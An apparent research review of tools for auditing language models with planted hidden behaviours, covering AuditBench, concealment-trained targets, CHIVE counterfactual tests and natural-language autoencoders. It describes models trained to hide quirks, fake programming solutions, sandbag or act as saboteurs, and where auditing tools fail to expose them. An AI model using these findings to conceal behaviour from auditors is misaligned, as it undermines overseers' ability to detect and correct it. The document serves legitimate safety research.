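Chat alone was enough to find behaviours that appear in most replies, such as flattery. The white-box tools helped on one type of target, the document-trained models with supervised concealment. On these models, the white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The white-box average includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points below chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the prefill vector were the strongest. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

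The white-box tools made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with supervised concealment. On the KTO models, they lowered success by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones. Conversation-trained KTO models were the hardest overall. Nine of the twelve tools did worse on them than chat alone, and none beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

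There are only 14 targets of each type, so one behaviour can account for much of an average. For example, some targets express scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document-trained version with supervised concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. The 13 extra successes on this target, out of 224 runs for the type, raise the oracle's average by 5.8 percentage points.

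Sheshadri and colleagues had also used that target, along with 11 others, to try out tool designs and settings before the main experiment. All 12 had supervised concealment. This tuning may be partly why the tools did better on these models than on the KTO models, although it did not produce a similar gain on the conversation-trained models.

It is also hard to attribute the scaffolded tools' lead to black-box access itself. The limit of 25,000 tokens per investigation covers what the agent writes but not what its tools return. One call to a scaffolded tool can therefore supply 100 new responses from the target while using few of the agent's tokens, and the agent can direct the next call with a hint. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools accept no instructions and always return the same readings.

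### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigation. In one test, Haiku 4.5 read all of the tool's outputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the other, a stronger model that knew the behaviour judged whether individual outputs were strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations for it.

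The first is that agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never called it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding removes much of this problem because the agent no longer has to think of the inputs.

Tools can also distract an agent from questions it would otherwise have asked. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. The summaries helped with some behaviours. Agents identified the targets that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But they identified the targets that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs,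 down from 60. Honesty steering distracted agents in a different way, because steered targets often admitted to faults they did not have.

Finally, an agent may see relevant evidence and not draw the right hypothesis from it. This happened with SAE features for the target that fakes solutions to programming problems. One feature label was "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the behaviour. The agent made better use of the labels for the target that opposes AI regulation. They mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, and the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. For this target, SAEs raised detection from 1 of 16 runs to 8.

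The difference may lie in how much the agent had to work out for itself. It could bring out a bias against AI regulation just by discussing the topic, but to expose the faked solutions it also had to think of setting an impossible problem. The same difficulty arises with plain text. Petri's summaries of one target described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but agents mistook this planted behaviour for flattery.

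### What a failed investigation rules out

Zero uplift can come from the output itself, the consumer, or the way the researchers packaged the output. With text completion, the agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with scaffolding and about 35% without it, although it had the same kind of access to the target in both cases. Testing only the unscaffolded tool would have suggested that text completion is useless.

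The tests without an investigation help separate these causes. If Haiku 4.5 can name the behaviour from the outputs in one prompt but fails during an investigation, the outputs contain the information and the agent is using it badly. If only the judge that is given the answer recognises the evidence, the difficulty is forming the hypothesis. If even that judge finds nothing, the problem is the tool or the choice of prompts. *AuditBench* doesn't allow a clean diagnosis for SAEs, the logit lens or oracles, because these tests used readings from one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent received readings from 50.

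Evidence is also much easier to recognise when the answer is known. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried SAEs on models that hide their abilities, but only after the game had ended and they knew which models were doing so. The SAEs showed promise, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the investigators would have won with them.

The consumer's limits can also hide a tool's value. Cywiński and colleagues expected a list of 200 SAE descriptions to overwhelm their small investigator, so they split the task into several steps. Haiku 4.5 was not the most capable model in its family, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the packaging may matter less as agents improve. A better agent might learn more from a difficult output, but it might also find more behaviours through chat alone, so the tool would add less.

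*AuditBench* also doesn't measure false alarms. Every target has a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. A practical audit must also recognise harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, two of them harmless. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, although the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

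### Traces of narrow training

A tool might succeed in an auditing game because of how the researchers made the target. They usually plant a behaviour by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means further training of a finished model on examples that all concern one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this training changes the model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, mostly from the web, and calculated the average difference at each of the first five positions:

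*δⱼ* = average of (*h*ⱼ of the fine-tuned model − *h*ⱼ of the original model)

Here *h*ⱼ is the activation at position *j* in a middle layer. When the researchers converted this difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training data. If the training had affected only the planted behaviour, the difference should contain little about that behaviour, because the input text is unrelated to it. Steering the model with the difference made it write text that resembled the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with text that resembled a cake manual.

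An agent running on GPT-5 received these words and steered replies and could send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent without this information could send 50 prompts and did so for 39%. Few descriptions were precise, with the first agent scoring 4 or more out of 5 on only 30% of the organisms and the second on 1%.

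Minder and colleagues think the difference is a form of overfitting. When all the examples concern cakes, a model can improve its predictions through a constant slight bias towards cakes. To test this, they restored the original model's activations along the direction of the difference. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left almost no such trace.

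They recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. With equal amounts of unrelated and relevant text, the traces were too weak for any of their agents to average more than 2 out of 5, although some models also learned the planted facts less well. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, where they trained the target models for the secret word and the user's gender without unrelated data. This made the white-box tools unrealistically effective at finding the word. They trained the later versions on ten times as many unrelated examples as relevant ones.

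The success of text completion on *AuditBench* may have a related cause. The scaffolded version of the tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained targets with supervised concealment and 82.6% on those with KTO. These targets learned the behaviour from documents describing it, so a tool that makes them continue a document is well suited to recovering the description. It would not have this advantage with a model that acquired the same behaviour without training on such documents.

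### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Comparing types of target model is difficult if one type displays the behaviour more often. *The Model Organism Lottery* controls for this. Its 61 models each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. The researchers trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until nearly all versions displayed the quirk at similar rates. They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

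The tools' success still varied widely, and which training method left a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Retraining one quirk with the examples in a different order made little difference, so the variation is probably not just noise. But the tools usually did badly when the researchers had worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards.

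Activation oracles also did badly when a fresh model had learned the quirk from another model's replies. They led to the right answer 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained on the quirk directly. The other model's replies express the quirk in its normal style, so the fresh model may not pick up the stylistic oddities of specially written training data.

Mixing unrelated data into the training set was a less reliable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made no clear difference in four. A mixed training set therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic test. All of these models have only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones.

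*How to train your model organism* extends the comparison to behaviours that a medical model might pick up by accident. Its targets favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An agent investigated 163 of them three times each, and each use of a white-box tool took up two of its 15 turns. SAEs, honesty steering and the Jacobian lens all helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without these tools, the agent did best on targets that mentioned the bias in their step-by-step reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79).

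Training errors can also affect a benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their original KTO targets continued past the end of a reply and wrote the user's next message, because about 11% of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's. Correcting the data reduced the rate of such replies from 66.3% to 0.6% in the worst target, and the researchers repeated all of their experiments.

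Published comparisons that use the earlier results may no longer hold. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tests an add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. In that paper, the add-on has a 59% success rate on *AuditBench*, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Those figures do not match the corrected benchmark, where scaffolded text completion reached 58.0%, so the add-on's lead is uncertain.

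No one knows which training method produces models most like those auditors will eventually face. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways, and *The Model Organism Lottery* adds that these models should display the hidden behaviour equally often. Even passing all these tests would show only that a tool is useful on planted behaviours, and Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether that benefit carries over to behaviours that nobody planted.

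## Predicting behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on unusual behaviours that ordinary models already show, so their results don't depend on how anyone planted a behaviour. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for a surprising behaviour and then tests which changes to the prompt remove it. They turned these experiments into questions for a consumer model. SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) had all helped investigators find planted behaviours, but none of them improved the consumer model's performance on these questions.

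### From a strange answer to a tested cause

One of the behaviours is a small programming mistake. A user asks Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma usually claims the result lies between 2 and 9.

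CHIVE finds and investigates such mistakes in four steps:

1. Sample: the target answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 responses to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour in them is, from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of the responses, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
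3. Investigate: an agent running on Opus edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changed. It runs 10 to 15 such experiments. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, does the counting by answering the same yes-or-no question about every response.
4. Verify: Opus judges, on a scale of 1 to 10, how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations with an average score of at least 8 over five judgements.

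For randomNum, the agent suspected the names of the parameters. When it renamed max and min to a and b, the mistake fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Its other experiments narrowed down the cause:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
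| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 43% |
| Remove the surrounding animation code | 93% |

Gemma makes the error because of names that suggest limits, not because of anything else in the script. This explanation covers Gemma's behaviour but not its internal computation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they score consumers only on the measured outcomes of the edits.

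### Turning experiments into questions

Each investigation yields up to two true claims and two false ones. Each claim includes a description of the behaviour, its original rate, one edit, and a prediction that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points in either direction. The researchers label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between.

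Renaming the parameters to a and b changed the error rate by 83 points, so it can be used for a true claim. Adding the comment changed it by about 13 points, which is small enough for a false claim. Asking for bugs changed it by 43 points, so it can't be used for either. The false claims are plausible because each began as a hypothesis that the agent chose to test.

The gap between 15 and 50 points prevents sampling noise from making most labels wrong. With 30 responses before and after the edit, the measured change has a standard error of up to about 13 points, so an edit that does nothing would almost never lead to a claim being labelled true. The false labels are less reliable, because an edit with a real effect of 30 points would show a change of 15 or less roughly one time in nine.

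Gemma's 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues removed those with vague mechanisms, such as the claim that a story's hero changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording. They also removed claims based on edits that changed several things at once and claims whose effects disappeared when another agent repeated the edit. This left 1,294 claims, 682 of them true.

The consumer, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and a claim and gives the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline it has nothing else. In the other conditions it may also use one tool to read Gemma's activations, but it may not change them or edit the prompt. The correct label is the result of an edit, so a consumer that could make the edit would see the answer instead of predicting it. Steering, which changes the activations directly, is also excluded because it could come close to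 running the same experiment.

### No tool beat the transcript

The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because Opus models had also produced the claims. The table gives each consumer's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones:

| Given to the consumer | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
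| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Every tool lowered every consumer's score, but the drops for Opus and GPT-5.5 are too small to matter. Gemini's score fell by 0.139 with the NLA and by 0.047 with the SAE. A placebo made of readings from an unrelated transcript would help show whether Gemini did worse because of the content of the descriptions or because of the amount of text.

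Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to make the tools work. They varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64, but every change in Opus's AUROC fell between −0.012 and +0.004, and none was statistically significant. In case the consumer was choosing the wrong positions, they gave it the NLA's descriptions of every position at once for short transcripts. They also had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. None of this produced uplift. They also found no uplift for a second target, Qwen3-8B, or on the full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma.

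Some evidence suggests that the tools failed despite having room to improve on transcript-only predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained two target models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict the outcomes of edits to their own prompts. On unfiltered claims, the trained models beat Opus 4.8's transcript-only AUROC by 0.015 and 0.033. These margins are small, but they show that better predictions than Opus's were possible for those targets.

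### The cause and the behaviour without the link

An investigator in an auditing game can often succeed by looking in the activations for a concept that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word that the target refuses to say. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this strategy fails for natural behaviours, because the cause is usually already in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions for randomNum included the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the consumer, but anyone reading the transcript could already see the names and the mistaken range, and the question was whether the names had caused the mistake.

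The researchers used a language model to search the NLA's output for explicit answers to that question, covering 479 true claims, where the edit did change the behaviour. The output almost always described both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only three claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every position in the transcript, instead of only those the consumer had chosen, raised the figure to 1.2%.

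Indirect clues were more common. A second judge, which did not know the labels, found at least one clue supporting the causal link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The clues alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the consumer's transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001, so they were almost entirely redundant with those predictions. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a similar problem with oracles. When asked why a reasoning model had changed course, they often answered correctly, but an experiment with edited text suggested they were mostly repeating nearby keywords.

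The tools influenced the consumer's verdicts. With the NLA, Opus reversed its verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and more than four fifths of these reversals were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so overall accuracy fell by about two points. AUROC moved less because it depends only on how the consumer ranks the claims, and becoming equally sceptical of all of them leaves the ranking unchanged.

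Some of this scepticism seems to come from treating a cause's absence from the tool's output as evidence that there is no causal link. In one case from an earlier run, a user asked Gemma for the best small model for a chatbot, and it recommended MiniLM, which turns sentences into vectors and can't write text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt also required the chatbot to reply in natural language. From the transcript, the consumer gave this a probability of 50%. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention the difference between models that encode text and models that generate it, so the consumer correctly concluded that the added requirement would have no effect and lowered the probability to 25%.

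The same inference failed on another prompt. Gemma invented a story about secret charity when asked to write about the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity from the story. The NLA's description of the word "Crew" did not mention giving or beneficiaries, and the consumer wrongly lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 34% to 20%.

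A description can also mislead by suggesting the wrong cause. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped Gemma from using it. From the transcript alone, the consumer gave a 56% probability that the change would have this effect. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the consumer concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its estimate to 32%. Gemma may well have represented xqc as a famous streamer, in which case an accurate description of the activation made the prediction worse.

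### Help for weak consumers, harm for strong ones

CHIVE's written reports can also be used to train a model to explain its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 22,000 reports on its own behaviour, each listing the likely causes, the experiments that supported them and the hypotheses that had failed. They then asked the model to explain new behaviours and gave its explanations to five consumer models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Each consumer predicted the outcomes of edits both with and without seeing the explanation.

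The explanations did not help the consumer models before training, but afterwards they helped the weakest ones and hurt the strongest. Qwen3.5-397B, trained on investigations it had carried out, showed the same pattern.

Suppose, for example, that an explanation implies the right answer for 70% of edits and that every consumer follows it. A consumer that would have got 60% right without help gains ten percentage points, while one that would have got 80% right loses ten.

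The trained explanations tended to be specific, confident and wrong. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B judged whether the writer of a personal story had behaved badly, after the user had given an opinion. The researchers then asked the model why it had reached its verdict. The trained model cited the user's opinion almost as often when the opinion had not changed its answer (82% of cases) as when it had (84%). Before training, it cited the opinion in 1% of cases of either kind.

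The ranking of two outputs can therefore reverse when the consumer changes. A researcher who tested these explanations only on the weakest consumer would conclude that training had improved them, while one who used only Opus 4.8 would conclude the opposite, and each would be right about the consumer they tested. The relevant consumer is the model that will use the output, and a result from last year's consumer may stop applying as models improve.

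An NLA's effect also depends on more than the consumer's strength. Gemini's unaided AUROC was only 0.021 below Opus's, but the NLA lowered Gemini's score far more than Opus's. Testing several consumers from different developers would reveal such cases, as it did here.

### Why not just run the experiment?

Karvonen and colleagues accept that a tool that predicts the outcome of an edit has no direct use, since anyone who can sample from the target can make the edit and see what happens. They argue that interpretability tools are most valuable for questions whose answers nobody can check, but that a test needs checkable answers. CHIVE is therefore a proxy that uses similar questions whose answers are available.

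The real questions the researchers have in mind appear in Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes about its models. For these reports, investigators use activation-reading tools to ask, for example, whether a model behaved well only because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers argue that if the tools can't identify a simple cause that an experiment can confirm, people have less reason to trust them on causes that can't be tested this way.

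This justifies the test, but it doesn't establish that the tools would also fail on harder questions. CHIVE keeps only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, so the cause is nearly always in the text that the baseline consumer reads. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, a co-author calls the setting a fair test and the result a negative update, but says it doesn't test the strongest case for interpretability. That case concerns questions that behaviour alone can't easily settle. For instance, it is very hard to write a test in which a model could kill someone and would still believe the situation was real.

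Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that a reader of activations can outperform a reader of transcripts only on claims that the transcript leaves open. CHIVE contains such claims. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the baseline consumer gave 933 claims a probability between 25% and 75%. The tools did not help with these either, so redundancy with the transcript only partly explains why they don't help.

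The behaviours in system cards may also suit the tools better. Most behaviours in CHIVE are coding mistakes or odd choices in stories, while a system card might describe a model writing code to fool a grader. In their summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer representations. They also note that system cards often contain claims about what a model believed, and a tool could detect a belief without predicting the effect of any edit.

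However, such claims often imply a prediction. If a report concludes that a model considered its workaround for a permission check legitimate, readers will find this reassuring only if they infer that the model would have respected the check had it thought the workaround illegitimate. Nobody has tested that inference, and it has the same form as the claims on which the tools gave no uplift. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence and reporting what a reader of the transcript alone would have concluded. Both recommendations apply even if the tools work better on beliefs.

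### Suggesting causes and choosing between them

Another objection is that CHIVE tests the wrong skill. Its consumer judges a possible cause it is given, but a tool might be more useful for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) recommends using NLAs to generate hypotheses, partly because their descriptions can contain false details.

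Karvonen and colleagues replied with a small experiment on four of that paper's case studies. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, for their five best guesses. Both models had finished training before the paper appeared. The table shows how often, in ten attempts, the published cause was the first guess or among the first three:

| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first guess / first three | Opus 4.5: first guess / first three |
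|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result and reports the right one | Had already worked out the answer itself | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Had chosen a rhyme before starting the second line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Keeps stating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | Had memorised a wrong label in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

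The experiment shows that the NLA was not needed to think of these causes. It is weaker evidence about hypothesis generation in general, because there are only four cases and people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions. The couplet study also repeats an earlier finding about another Claude model, and that finding may have been in the guessing models' training data. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could come close to the right cause of almost any behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, but they have not measured this.

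If guesses are that easy to produce, the hard part is deciding which one to pursue. A tool that pointed towards the right one would save a lot of experiments, and CHIVE measures whether a tool can do this. The reply therefore holds only when an investigator already has a specific behaviour to explain, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone scanning thousands of transcripts for signs of concealment, or looking for a fine-tuned model's quirk, can't ask for guesses about a behaviour they haven't noticed.

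Denamganaï's experiment gives a separate reason to doubt that NLA descriptions are good for choosing between similar accounts. It used the half of the NLA that turns text back into an activation, rather than a consumer model, and scored each account by how closely the resulting activation matched the real one. The original description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points. Those false claims were about the content of the conversation, so the result doesn't directly cover claims about causes.

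### Tools that do more than read activations

The three tools CHIVE tested all read activations. Karvonen and colleagues count this as a limitation and don't resolve it. The causal link may be absent from the activations and recoverable only from the model's weights or a circuit. Or it may be present in a form that current tools don't express, in which case training the tools better or using them differently could help.

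One of CHIVE's examples shows why the link might be hard to find. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was moved to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. The co-author who commented on the study thought a tool might have highlighted the show's position as unusually prominent. A reader suggested that the model may just have learned that lists tend to start with the best item. If so, there may be little intermediate processing for a tool to detect.

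Methods that intervene can trace such an influence more directly. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied the effect of a user suggesting that the writer of a personal story is in the wrong. The suggestion reduced the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 72.3% to 62.5%, but only 113 of 500 responses mentioned it. The researchers kept a response fixed and trained a small module to change the model's activations until the model made the same predictions as it would under the other prompt. They then identified the positions where the changes mattered most. Much of the influence passed through the wording of the question and through punctuation and line breaks, which a person reading the response would ignore.

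Their method requires the model's predictions under both prompts, so its input already includes the result that CHIVE's consumers have to predict. It can show where a known cause takes effect, but it would provide uplift on CHIVE only if its output helped a consumer predict the effect of a different edit.

A model could also answer questions about itself without any text description of its activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the model's weights and activations, and its training includes questions produced with the CHIVE procedure. It averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on tests such as detecting flattery, lies and attempts to cheat on programming tasks. A stronger outside model reading the transcripts scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796. Two larger models trained on the same data as the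 observer scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests the observer benefited from sharing weights with the model it was judging.

That advantage may be smaller than it looks. Both of the larger models did worse than the outside model without this training, so the training may have suited them badly. Karvonen and colleagues also ran this kind of comparison on CHIVE's claims and found no advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of the two models, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The observer's tests cover what a model did in a finished transcript, not what it would do after an edit, so the observer's high score doesn't show that it would have succeeded where the three tools failed.

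## Descriptions scored by whether activations can be rebuilt from them

The natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) that gave no uplift on CHIVE's questions are trained on a different test. An NLA is a pair of language models. One describes an activation of the target model in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The second model is a consumer of the descriptions, but the two models are trained together, so the reconstruction score can rise because they have adapted to each other, whether or not the descriptions have become more accurate.

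### How the pair learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the writer the *activation verbaliser* and the reader the *activation reconstructor*. Both start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one it has to rebuild. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the target on some text, record its activation *h* at one position in a chosen layer, and rescale *h* to length 1.
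2. Give the verbaliser a fixed prompt in which *h* takes the place of one token, and let it write a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give *z* to the reconstructor, and convert its activation at the last token into an estimate *ĥ*.
4. Measure the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with small errors.

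The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation, which is the best guess a reconstructor could make without a description. FVE is therefore a kind of normalised uplift, the share of this baseline's error that the descriptions remove.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin with a *warm start*, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. Both halves of the NLA then train on these lists and the matching activations, which brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned in the warm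 start, and FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

The warm start also helps explain why the descriptions read like reports of a model's thoughts. Opus guessed from the text what a model might be processing, without access to any activations, and the verbaliser learned to write in the same way.

### What the descriptions get right and wrong

Some of what the verbaliser writes corresponds to something the target uses. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet it had to complete, the NLA described a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit, habit and carrots in the description with a mouse, a house and cheese. They rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. About half of the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

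NLAs also helped in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues designed. Agents with an NLA could discover the target's hidden objective without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The NLA mainly helped the agents connect the odd behaviours they found to their common cause, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

However, the descriptions contain many false statements. For example, an NLA might describe a passage about a historical dynasty as mentioning a particular king when it doesn't. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training, even as FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes, especially themes that recur at neighbouring positions. They could measure errors only in claims about the text, which anyone can check, and not in claims about the model's internal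 processing.

### Why a false detail costs so little

Suppose the verbaliser names a randomly chosen king whenever it describes a passage about a particular dynasty. The name carries no information about the activation, so the reconstructor learns to ignore it, and the verbaliser then gets the same reward whichever king it names. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) makes the general point that the objective can't favour a true claim over a false one if both lead to the same reconstruction.

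Denamganaï measured the effect in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The rebuilt activations pointed about 22 degrees away from the real ones to begin with. Changing one token of a description moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at a right angle to the existing error. A small sideways step hardly changes the distance to the real activation:

cos(new error) = cos(22°) × cos(1.6°), so the new error is about 22.06°

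The measured increase for descriptions with one false claim was also 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

A description can therefore be good enough to pick out its activation and still be wrong about it. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, tested this kind of matching in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026). For each of 1,000 activations, Chalnev generated a description, rebuilt an activation from it and found the nearest match among the originals. The match was correct 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev cautions that this mostly confirms that activations can be recovered from the descriptions, not that the descriptions are good. A smaller test by Denamganaï, with 40 activations, supports this caution. The original descriptions identified the correct activation 95.0% of the time, and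 versions with falsified claims did so 94.9% of the time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) separates two parts of a description. An *identifying* clause picks out the activation, for example by noting that it occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A *characterising* clause describes what the activation does, for example that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the identifying clause. If the characterising clause also affects the reconstruction, its score depends on where it moves the estimate, not on whether it is true.

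According to the paper, the couplet experiment is not a counterexample, because its evidence came from steering the model and watching its output, which is a separate test from reconstruction. Editing the supposed plan did change what the model wrote, but a false clause that led to the same vector would have received an equally high reconstruction score.

The same argument applies to claims that a model knows it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA flagged signs of this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding transcripts. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned a test. The signs became less common, or no more common, when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. These results show that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use. It could be a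 belief about being tested, but it could also be a representation of how artificial the prompt looks, which would change in the same way.

The paper recommends reporting the two kinds of clause separately and treating a characterising clause as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. Researchers could edit the clause, rebuild the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and steer the target model with the difference, as in the couplet experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for the clause.

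### Testing one claim at a time

Dingeto turned this concern into a measurement. The audit first rescales the similarity between the rebuilt and real activations so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

*r* = (cos(*ĥ*, *h*) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between a reconstruction and an unrelated activation. A language model then changes one claim *c* in the description and nothing else. The claim's *grounding* is the resulting drop in the score:

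grounding(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with *c* changed)

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. Grounding shows whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, not whether the claim is true.

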